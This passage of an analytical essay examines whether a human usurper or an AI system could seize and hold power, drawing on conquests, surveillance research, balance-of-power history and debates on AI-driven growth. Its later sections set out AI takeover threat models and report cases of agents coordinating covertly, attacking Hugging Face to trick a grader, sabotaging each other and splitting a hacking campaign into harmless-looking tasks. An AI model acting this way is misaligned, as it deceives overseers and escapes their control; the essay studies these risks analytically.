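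Pizarro and his partner, Diego de Almagro, both claimed Cuzco. Almagro seized the city in 1537, and Pizarro's brothers defeated and executed him the next year. In June 1541 some of Almagro's followers broke into Pizarro's house in Lima and killed him. They proclaimed Almagro's son governor, but a royal official defeated him in 1542 and had him executed.

The Spanish Crown then tried to limit the conquerors' grants of native labour and tribute, and to take them away from men who had fought in the civil war. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a revolt, and his army killed the king's viceroy in battle in 1546. The historian William Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru* (1847) describes how the Crown recovered the country through a priest, Pedro de la Gasca, who arrived without an army. Gasca offered pardons and withdrew the laws that had provoked the revolt. Gonzalo's fleet changed sides.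 In 1548 most of his soldiers deserted on the battlefield, and he was beheaded the next day.

The four Pizarro brothers and Almagro led the conquest of Peru. Four of these five men died violently within 16 years of entering Peru, and the fifth, Hernando Pizarro, spent some 20 years in a Spanish prison. Yet Spain ruled Peru until the 1820s. Kokotajlo points out that the conquerors succeeded while fighting each other, but the success was Spain's rather than their own. Most settlers eventually accepted the authority of a distant king, and native people could not easily exploit the conquerors' quarrels because Manco and Paullu were on opposite sides. A usurper with no such authority to fall back on might not survive the same quarrels.

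### Surveillance and the safety of crowds

AI might let a ruler control people with far fewer collaborators. Protesters have usually been safer in larger crowds. If the police can arrest 200 people a day, someone in a crowd of 1,000 has a 20% chance of arrest, but someone in a crowd of 100,000 has only a 0.2% chance. If AI can identify 40% of the people in either crowd from camera footage, and the state can punish them later, everyone's risk of punishment rises to at least 40%, and being in a larger crowd offers little protection.

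*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition technology. According to Carvalho's summary in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and it reduced later unrest. The purchases also spurred the companies selling it to innovate.

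Unrest often dies down without new cameras, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. The economists instead used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology than in places that had bought less. This is fairly strong evidence that the technology reduces unrest, but it concerns mostly local protests against a well-established government with a large, obedient police force. According to Carvalho, a second paper by the same economists shows that China exports the technology widely, especially to autocracies and weak democracies.

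After cameras identify a protester, someone still has to impose a penalty, but software can now do some of that work. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 people red, which barred them from travelling. Many were bank customers who had planned to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. After a public outcry, the authorities punished the officials involved.

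That November, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though it was also responding to their economic cost and the spread of the virus. Police then used phone records and video to trace some of the protesters. Surveillance did not stop people from protesting when they were angry enough and many others felt the same, but it may have made them less likely to protest again.

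### When rulers no longer need workers or taxpayers

Carvalho worries more that ordinary people would lose their leverage over rulers. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some of their wealth and power because they feared revolts and strikes and needed healthy, educated workers. Even a feudal lord had to keep peasants alive to grow his food. If AI and robots did this work, he argues, elites would have no material reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income.

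Taxes have also given people leverage, because a government that depends on tax revenue has to keep the economy working. Carvalho describes a worst case, which he presents as unlikely, where mass unemployment reduces income tax revenue and leaves governments dependent on the companies that own the AI. As part of this scenario, he imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots for its own household. The robots grow the food and clean the house, so the family buys very little and the state has few transactions to tax.

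*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the related argument that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people to function. If AI gradually replaced people as workers, officials and soldiers, institutions would have less reason to serve them, even if nobody planned to seize power. A general strike like the one that defeated Kapp might then no longer stop a usurper.

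How much leverage people would lose to automation depends on which jobs they still did. Suppose people do 90% of a country's work and half of them strike. If output falls in proportion to the work left undone, it drops by 45%. If machines do 80% of the work, the same strike reduces output by only 10%. But some jobs matter far more than their share of the work. If power stations still need human engineers, a few thousand of them could stop nearly everything, including the machines, by striking.

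In Iran, for example, the shah got most of his revenue from oil by the 1970s, so he needed little from taxpayers but depended on a small group of oil workers. In the autumn of 1978 about 37,000 of them went on strike, and within weeks production fell from nearly six million barrels a day to less than two million. The strike was one of the main reasons he had to flee in January 1979.

Automation would therefore concentrate leverage in fewer workers before eliminating it. A ruler could pay the remaining essential workers well and watch them closely, which is far easier with 5,000 people than with five million. These workers could protect everyone else only if they were willing to risk their privileged positions. Once machines could do these jobs too, strikes of any size would be ineffective.

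A ruler who doesn't need people might still look after them. Qatar and Kuwait depend largely on oil and gas revenue, and their rulers give citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs. But these rulers may do this because they still fear unrest, and they give far less to the migrant workers they can deport. This fits Carvalho's view that fear of revolt helps protect people. If AI policing removed that fear too, people would have to rely on the ruler's goodwill.

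### Sabotage and AI in the hands of resisters

People who could no longer strike could still sabotage the infrastructure that AI depends on. AI runs in large data centres that need power lines, cooling and a steady supply of parts, and their locations are hard to keep secret. In April 2013 gunmen fired on an electrical substation near San Jose, California, and knocked out 17 transformers in less than an hour. But operators prevented a major blackout by rerouting power from elsewhere. Saboteurs would have to hit many sites at about the same time and keep hitting them while the ruler repaired the damage.

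Organising sabotage would be difficult under close surveillance. Sabotage is also a crime that a few people commit in secret, so it lacks the strength that Chenoweth and Stephan found in mass participation. It would be most effective early on, while the new ruler still relied on human guards and repair crews who might help the saboteurs. A ruler with robot guards and many dispersed data centres would have much less to fear from it.

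Resisters could also use AI to plan operations, find holes in surveillance, forge records or fly drones. Carvalho thinks his worst case is less likely if advanced AI is cheap to build and run, and argues that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made this more plausible. But access to a similar model would not give resisters equal power, because a ruler with a thousand times as many chips could run far more copies of it.

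The war in Myanmar suggests how such a contest might go. Resistance groups were early to use cheap commercial drones, which they modified to drop explosives on army posts. For a time this helped make up for their lack of aircraft. Then the army bought thousands of drones and jamming equipment, and regained much of the advantage. New technology seems to have helped the weaker side while the stronger side was still adapting. A usurper who controlled the best AI from the start might not give resisters even that much time.

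### Human collaborators with an AI ruler

An AI system that tried to take power itself might begin by finding allies, much as Cortés did. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually become the real rulers. Some allies might not know they were serving the AI, while others might know but still consider their human enemies the greater danger, as the Tlaxcalans considered the Aztecs a greater danger than the Spanish.

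People might unite against an AI more readily than the peoples of Mexico united against Spain, because the AI would more obviously threaten all of them. But they would have to recognise the threat in time, and the AI would have strong reason to make itself useful until it was strong enough to do without them. Until then, its human workers could bargain with it or strike.

The Spaniards broke many of the promises they made to their native allies. But Tlaxcala kept its own government and some special privileges for generations, partly because Spain still needed Tlaxcalan soldiers and settlers. An AI system that could build and maintain everything it depended on would not have that reason to keep its promises.

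## Whether outside rivals would have time to respond

Even if a ruler's own people could not strike or revolt, foreign governments might still remove the ruler, as they removed Napoleon in 1815. But they need time to agree on a plan and raise armies, and AI might give one country an overwhelming lead before they did either.

### Balancing and bandwagoning

When one state becomes much stronger than its neighbours, they can combine against it, which political scientists call balancing, or join it, which they call bandwagoning. A state can also balance on its own by building up its forces or copying the stronger state's weapons. Many scholars have regarded balancing as the normal response and concluded that no state can dominate the others for long. Most of their evidence came from modern Europe.

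In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested this on eight cases from elsewhere, including ancient Assyria, India, China and Rome, and found no general tendency towards balance. A companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), reports that one state came to dominate in case after case.

One reason rivals may not combine in time is free riding, which also keeps a dictator's allies from acting. Each threatened state would like the others to do the fighting. Suppose a rising power has a strength of 5 and four neighbours have a strength of 2 each. Together the neighbours have 8, which is enough to stop it, but any three would also be enough, so each is tempted to stay out. If two stay out, the other two lose. Once the rising power has absorbed one neighbour, it has 7 and the remaining three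 have only 6, so it is too late to combine.

Kaufman and colleagues add that governments are often unsure which power to fear, and that reforms to strengthen a state usually hurt someone influential at home. They also describe how newcomers from the edge of a system can restore the balance, as Russia and the United States did in Europe. A state trying to dominate the whole world would face no such newcomers.

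These cases show that outsiders often fail to stop a rising power even when they have generations to do it. Rome, for example, took more than two centuries to gain control of the Mediterranean. These cases are weaker evidence about sudden rises, which give rivals less time to respond but also a clearer warning.

### How Qin divided its rivals

Qin, the state that unified China in 221 BC, faced several rivals that could have stopped it by acting together. Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, counts 51 times that Qin started a war involving great powers after it began major reforms in 356 BC. Its rivals formed an alliance in response only eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances. Meanwhile, the six other leading states kept attacking each other.

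Qin encouraged these divisions. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon his alliance with the state of Qi. The king agreed, but Qin gave him only six *li*. He attacked Qin in anger and lost, and Qi did not help him. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander drove Qin back, but Qin bribed officials to spread a rumour that the commander wanted his own king's throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance fell apart.

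The nine-year conquest that created the Qin empire came after more than a century of gradual expansion. By 257 BC, Qin already held about half the territory of the Chinese states. Its strategist Li Si later urged the king to conquer the remaining states quickly, because they might recover and form another alliance.

### Napoleon's empire

Napoleon came close to dominating Europe by similar means. Hui argues that earlier European rulers had weakened themselves by hiring mercenaries, borrowing heavily and selling public offices, whereas revolutionary France introduced conscription and taxed its people more directly. By 1810 Napoleon controlled or was allied with most of the continent.

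But France's reforms alarmed its neighbours, while Qin had looked for decades like one ambitious state among several. France also depended on allies. They supplied about half of the 600,000 troops Napoleon mobilised against Russia in 1812, whereas Qin raised a similar number from its own population to conquer Chu. After the Russian campaign failed, Prussia and Austria turned against Napoleon with armies they had rebuilt. Britain, which could borrow far more easily than France, helped pay for the war. Coalition troops entered Paris in March 1814.

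The coalition that defeated Napoleon in 1814 was the sixth formed against France since 1792, so Europe had needed more than 20 years and several failures to form one that succeeded. When Napoleon returned in 1815, the same powers could respond within weeks because their diplomats were already meeting in Vienna and many of their troops had not gone home.

Castro objects in *The Chinese Case Against Balance of Power* that power is relative, so if all the Chinese states were reforming, reform alone cannot explain why one of them beat the rest. Hui says Qin's reforms went further than its rivals', but this is hard to measure independently of Qin's victory. Two cases also can't show which of the many differences between China and Europe mattered most. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that a coalition will always form in time.

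### Nazi Germany

Germany took Austria and most of what is now the Czech Republic in 1938 and 1939 without a war. It then conquered Poland, Denmark, Norway, the Low Countries and France in less than ten months. Other powers were slow and inconsistent in opposing Germany. Britain and France declared war over Poland but did little to help it. The Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland with Germany, and then supplied Germany with grain and oil until the day of the German invasion.

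Hitler helped create the coalition that defeated Germany. He attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 and declared war on the United States that December, while Britain was still fighting. Hui's point about Napoleon also applies to Hitler: anyone who wants to dominate everyone must eventually attack neutrals and partners, so overreach is hard to separate from the ambition itself.

Distance gave Germany's enemies time to turn their larger resources into weapons. In 1940 the United States built about 13,000 aircraft, only slightly more than Germany did. In 1944 it built about 96,000, while Germany built about 40,000. Germany had no way to reach American factories, and the Soviet Union had moved factories east, beyond the German army's reach. A faster war might have ended before this production could affect the outcome.

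### How long a lead has to last

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A ruler with such a lead must still finish consolidating power before rivals catch up or find another way to respond, so how long the lead lasts matters as much as its size.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Four years is a long lead, but the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and occupying the Soviet Union would have taken millions of soldiers. Most American leaders also did not want to attempt it. Soviet scientists had help from spies inside the American project.

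AI might help rivals respond faster, but it might also let a ruler build weapons and replace officials in months. Government decisions would probably not speed up as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the past century happen ten times as fast, so the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis become 31 hours. If rivals had only a few weeks to respond, an alliance whose members have to consult parliaments could easily act too late.

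How much a ruler has to consolidate also depends on how much they want to rule. A ruler who wants to keep one country only has to deter its enemies, but taking over the whole world requires a lead that lasts until every serious rival can no longer resist.

### When growth speeds up with size

A small lead can become a large one if bigger economies grow at a faster rate, but under ordinary growth they don't. If one country's output is 1, another's is 0.5, and both grow at the same constant rate, the first stays twice as large as the second.

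Now suppose that the growth rate is proportional to size, because AI turns output into more workers, who produce more output. The simplest version is

x′ = x²,

where x is output and x′ is how fast it increases. A country that starts at x₀ then has an output at time t of

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t).

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

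The follower in this example is always exactly one unit of time behind the leader, reaching at time 1 the size that the leader had at time 0. The ratio between their sizes grows because the leader grows by a larger and larger factor over that same delay.

Real growth can't follow this curve for long, because the leader's output would become infinite at time 1. Energy and raw materials are limited, factories take time to build, and research gets harder as people use up the easier discoveries. A few tasks that machines can't do could also hold back everything else. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* weighs several of these objections and concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. It also notes that growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented.

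If growth stops, the follower eventually catches up. Suppose neither country can exceed an output of 10. The leader reaches that limit at time 0.9 and the follower at time 1.9. The leader's output is at least five times the follower's only between times 0.75 and 1.5, which is 18 months if one unit of time is two years. A ruler who could disarm every rival within those 18 months might never face an equal, but one who needed three years would.

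The Industrial Revolution is a milder precedent. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, output per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and describes the administration's policy as laying the groundwork for American dominance.

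### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. Davidson calls the conclusions tentative and notes that most economists don't expect even AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade among rivals is the first obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely with each other, they would act like one larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else.

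Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is already 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could. If that ratio went from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

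However, no country makes everything it needs. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson argues that a leading country could accept a temporary loss while it learned to manage without trade. If ending trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a country with 60% of the total would still have 60%. It might also negotiate better terms by threatening to stop trading.

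He finds copying a much harder problem. Followers can adopt inventions without repeating the research, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI system might tell German workers how to build advanced robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots in Germany. Stopping such sales would take a large government effort and would make Americans poorer in the short run.

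Davidson suggests that a small group that had seized power might try to hold back foreign rivals even if a democracy would not. The group could use obedient AI systems to control the economy and forbid any trade that helped rivals catch up. If so, a domestic coup would make it less likely that foreign rivals had time to respond.

Allies who tried this together would have to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners could outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The junta members that Acemoglu and colleagues describe hesitate to expel a colleague for the same reason. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might hold such a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

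A country might also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead after others had copied its technology. But other countries would see this coming, and it isn't clear that a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of space.

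A single company would have a harder task. Suppose it owned $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world had $400 trillion. If these doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, which is closer to what Davidson expects soon after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion by then.

### Whether rivals could copy fast enough

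Kokotajlo, who studied the conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover, thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help rivals. He argues in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that human engineers take months or years to work out how a product was made. If AI made the leader's research 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and anything rivals copied would already be obsolete. He says spying would also become harder, because few humans would know the secrets.

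Davidson replied that the rivals would also have AI, so they could copy faster. They might buy access from competing American companies, or catch up once progress in AI software slowed. He also thought companies such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, since they could wait a few months and deal with the next AI developer.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed mainly about how long rivals would be without comparable AI. Kokotajlo expected the leader to use its lead to slow everyone else down, perhaps by sabotage or political manoeuvres. Davidson called this probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument. By the end of the exchange, Davidson still thought a single company probably wouldn't outgrow the world, but he found it more plausible than before.

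A rival could catch up faster by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The rival would immediately have the same AI, without needing to know how the leader trained it. It would still need chips to run the AI, and the theft wouldn't give it the leader's later models.

### How large the gaps are

No developer has had a long lead so far. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind the leading models. Davidson's Forethought paper gives examples of how followers keep up. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question, and the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build.

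Computing power is harder to copy than a training method. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, and Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest is for the United States and its allies to extend these controls against authoritarian countries.

A lead of a few months would matter more if AI sped up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated that effective training compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, was growing more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a rival six months behind has about a third as much as the leader. Davidson suggested in the LessWrong discussion that if AI greatly accelerated its own development, six months could separate the two by a factor of about a million.

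Leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so outsiders can't measure their true lead. Rivals may therefore respond too late, or attack out of fear of a lead that doesn't exist.

### Sabotage and nuclear deterrence

Rivals who couldn't catch up might try to slow the leader down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts, much as nuclear weapons deter war.

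Sabotage usually delays its target without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely thought to have built, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within a year or so. Even a short delay could matter if the leader in AI was only six months ahead. But rivals would have to notice the danger in time, and a leader with better AI would probably be better at defending its computers.

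Nuclear weapons are a stronger barrier. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. As long as that remains true, he argued, no amount of economic growth would give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson agreed that leaving this out was an oversight.

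But he replied that a country with such a large economic lead would probably eventually have the technology to destroy its rivals' weapons before they could use them. That technology would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a rival has 100 hidden missiles and the leader can destroy each one with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 99.9%, it is still about 10%. A weakness shared by all the missiles, such as one that let the leader track every submarine or block every launch order, would be far more dangerous to the rival than gradual improvements in the leader's aim.

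A country could also leave its rivals far behind without being able to conquer them. Nuclear weapons protect a government from invasion, but a threat to use them over lost trade or a claim in space would be hard to believe.

Nuclear deterrence also protects usurpers. The coalition that removed Napoleon in 1815 could march on Paris without risking the destruction of its own capitals. No coalition could safely invade the United States, Russia or China to remove someone who had seized the country and its nuclear weapons. Foreign governments could impose sanctions, shelter exiles or help resisters, and they might have years to do it, but they could not easily remove the ruler by force. Outside rivals may therefore be a weak limit on someone who wants to rule only one nuclear-armed country, even without AI.

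### Rivals of an AI system

An AI system that took power itself would alarm every government, but they might still find it hard to unite against it. Each could hope to profit from the AI's help, or fear that a rival would accept it first. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, a study of three historical systems with three great powers each, finds that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. It also finds that when one power suddenly declined, the other two had a strong incentive to race to prey on it. If an AI threw a country into chaos, other governments might see an opportunity before they recognised a common danger.

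Deterrence might also work poorly against an AI. A threat to destroy a city can deter a human ruler who needs its people, but an AI might not need them or care about them. It would care about its data centres, which rivals could threaten if they knew the locations. An AI with copies running secretly in many countries would be much harder to threaten, because a government might have to bomb its own territory to destroy them.

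Other advanced AI systems would probably be the most capable opponents of an AI trying to seize power. They could find its copies, match the speed of its decisions and keep its lead short. This would help people only if those systems remained under human control or aimed for the same outcome as people. Otherwise, they could make a deal with the first AI and divide the gains.

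## Whether an AI system that took power would hold together

An AI system that had beaten its outside rivals could still fall apart from within. A modern model runs as thousands of copies at once, each with its own instructions and record of what it has done, though people often speak of "the AI" as if it had a single will. Alexander's generals broke up his empire because each wanted it for himself, and it isn't obvious whether copies of one model would do the same.

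### What counts as one ruler

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. An AI that ruled only one of many independent countries would not be a singleton.

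A singleton can contain many agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might last forever, because surveillance and other technology could stop internal challengers from emerging. But a system only counts as a singleton if it can stop them, so the concept describes complete consolidation and can't be used to predict whether an AI that seized power would achieve it.

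It is also unclear what counts as one AI. *The Pando Problem* illustrates this with Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah that share the same genes and a single root system, and could reasonably be called one organism or thousands of trees. Similarly, "the AI" could mean one running copy, every copy of a model, or all the models a company has made. For an AI that took power, the important question is whether these copies and models would act against each other.

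### Copies and the logic of coalitions

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of juntas, members expel each other because those who remain get a larger share. We can apply the same logic to copies of an AI. This is only reasoning from a model, since nobody has observed AI systems sharing power over a country.

Suppose that all the copies have equal power and each wants resources for itself. Two copies can share power because neither has more than half. A group of three is unstable because any two could expel the third, and neither of the remaining two could then expel the other. A group of four is stable because expelling one copy would take the other three, and any of those three could be expelled next. The stable sizes keep doubling, to 8, 16 and so on. A group of 1,024 copies would be stable, but if one broke down, 512 of the remaining 1,023 would have just over half the power and would expel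 the other 511. The exact numbers mean little, but selfish copies would have as much reason to fight as generals do.

Suppose instead that every copy wants to cover the deserts with solar panels and doesn't care which copy does it. Expelling half the copies wouldn't benefit the others, and the fight would waste resources that could have gone into panels. Copies that share an impartial goal therefore lack the motive that splits juntas.

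Many copies might fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a copy values resources in another copy's hands at a fraction v of what they would be worth in its own, and a fight destroys a tenth of everything. Two of three equal copies gain by expelling the third if

0.9 × (1/2 + v/2) > 1/3 + 2v/3,

which is true when v is below about 0.54. For 512 copies thinking of expelling 511, the same calculation gives a threshold below 0.01. Each copy in such a large group has a tiny share either way, so even slight regard for the others is enough to keep the peace.

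The legal scholar Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems will probably favour themselves by default. Developers usually have to reward a system for what it does itself, because a reward it received whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would teach it almost nothing. If the system learns a goal that refers to itself, each exact copy's goal will refer to that copy instead, making it a competitor.

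Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues instead that evolution among computer emulations of human brains would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a later talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extends the argument to intelligent software in general and compares such groups to social insects. A copy that shuts down for the group may also lose very little, perhaps only what it has learned since that morning.

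Both arguments depend on how developers train the systems. Rewarding each copy for its own work would tend to produce the competitors that Salib describes, while rewarding a team for its joint result might produce something closer to Shulman's superorganisms.

### Copies with different instructions

Copies with the same values can still clash if they have different orders. Many systems in 2025 hardly had this problem. Grok 4 Heavy, for example, ran several copies of a model on the same task, so they had little reason to clash. But Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* points out that copies of the coding tool Claude Code could already interfere with each other when changing the same set of files.

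Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harsher test. Researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own malicious code as someone else's.

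The outcome of these conflicts depended heavily on the model. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one copy locking out the others or had not ended after four hours. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. Anthropic cautions that more capable models weren't always more peaceful, and some copies reached a truce only after one had won by force.

In many of the truces, the copies worked out that their orders conflicted, apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. Copies that ruled a country would have no human above them to ask. They would need a procedure for settling conflicts, or one copy whose decisions the rest accepted, which again raises the question of who controls that copy.

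Copies also differ in what they know. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies then carried out. Part of an AI government could use the same method to get copies to do work they would refuse if they saw the whole plan.

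Even copies that agree can cause a collapse by all doing the same thing. When Anthropic had agents share a computer system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with requests. In one run they submitted 2.4 million jobs, and the system accepted 117.

If the copies' goals drifted, this similarity could keep them together. Anderson argues that when something in a shared environment leads one copy astray, others are likely to follow. A government of copies might therefore stay united and keep power while abandoning the goals it started with.

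### The attack of July 2026

A much larger group of agents organised itself in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

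Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked so they could trick it into passing them. Within days they had created a loose hierarchy. A few coordinators handed out work, and particular agents owned shared files and could tell others to wait. These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, and another accidentally posted under someone else's name. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, although at least one seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

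Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, much like members of Shulman's superorganisms. But recruiters often looked for agents that had little to lose because they had nearly used up their computing budget or believed the grader would fail them anyway. One agent with more to lose prepared a similar experiment but cancelled it to protect its own result.

Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and the next day Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. We can't tell whether the group would have survived losing only its coordinators, because so many other agents stopped with them. But a later set of agents found the old messages and adopted the signing system, so some of the group's practices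 continued after most of its members had stopped.

The episode is very weak evidence about whether AI systems could hold power together. The agents cooperated for only about five days, and they wanted something that all of them could have at once. A trick that fooled the grader for one agent would probably work for the others too, so an agent lost nothing by sharing it. An army or a chip factory is different, because one group's control of it excludes everyone else's.

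The agents that took part were also unusually likely to cooperate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Anderson thinks most of those that found the messages were already looking for ways to cheat. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, OpenAI had been training a model that May to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinator made them more willing to defer to each other.

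In a summary of the full report, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that one unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity and another, GPT-5.6 Sol, for about 5%, so this was not a broad coalition of different AI systems. The incident does show that agents with a common aim can organise quickly without human direction. But this evidence has gaps, because Wijk and colleagues could examine only a limited period and had to rely on AI tools that often made mistakes.

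### Why an AI might not build a stronger successor

An AI ruler could avoid some conflicts by using only copies of one model. But a more capable model might govern better and be harder to overthrow, so the ruler would have reason to build one. Salib argues that the ruler might refuse, because a stronger AI would threaten it for the same reasons that a stronger AI threatens people.

Suppose a company rewards an AI for making paper clips, and the AI learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a stronger AI with the same reward. The stronger AI discovers that casting paper clips in moulds is faster, and learns to value casting. The company gets more paper clips, but the first AI has created a powerful rival that wants all the metal for casting.

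Real systems have learned the wrong goal in this way. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for using keys to open chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

In Salib's account, an AI's decision to improve itself depends on whether it can do so, whether it can see the danger, and whether it can align the improved version with its own goals. He expects it to recognise the danger first, because that is easiest, and to solve alignment last, so it would stop improving itself until then. He predicts that AI progress would level off for a while near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

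*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view, arguing that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. An AI might also find ways to become stronger that put its goals at less risk, such as running on faster chips or building narrow tools for particular jobs. Salib accepts that better hardware would be a fairly safe improvement, but thinks even a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities.

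An AI in danger might build a stronger successor despite the risk that it won't share the AI's goals. Suppose the AI expects people to replace it unless it becomes stronger, and has a 30% chance of surviving as it is. If a stronger successor would certainly survive and has a 40% chance of sharing its goals, building one gives those goals a better chance. But if the AI had already taken power and had a 95% chance of keeping it, it would do much better to wait. Salib's argument is therefore more convincing for an AI that already rules than for one still trying to take over.

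If other AI systems were improving themselves, competition could push even a ruling AI to take the same gamble. Salib thinks AI systems could agree to hold back more easily than people can, citing research in algorithmic game theory. That seems optimistic, because each system would have to check that none of the others was secretly building a successor.

An AI that solved alignment would avoid the problem of succession, because it could hand power to ever stronger successors that shared its goals, which no human dynasty has been able to do.

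### Bargains between different AI systems

Several AI systems from different developers might take power together. Some people hope to prevent this by playing the systems off against each other, since systems whose goals conflict with ours probably also have goals that conflict with one another. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they might ally anyway. They could all have reason to fear that people would shut them down or retrain them.

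Victory would remove that common danger. Redwood Research expects many misaligned systems to care mainly about themselves, or to be unsure what they would value after reflection and so unsure whether other AI systems would agree with them. A coalition of such systems would be much more like a junta than like a group of copies with an impartial goal.

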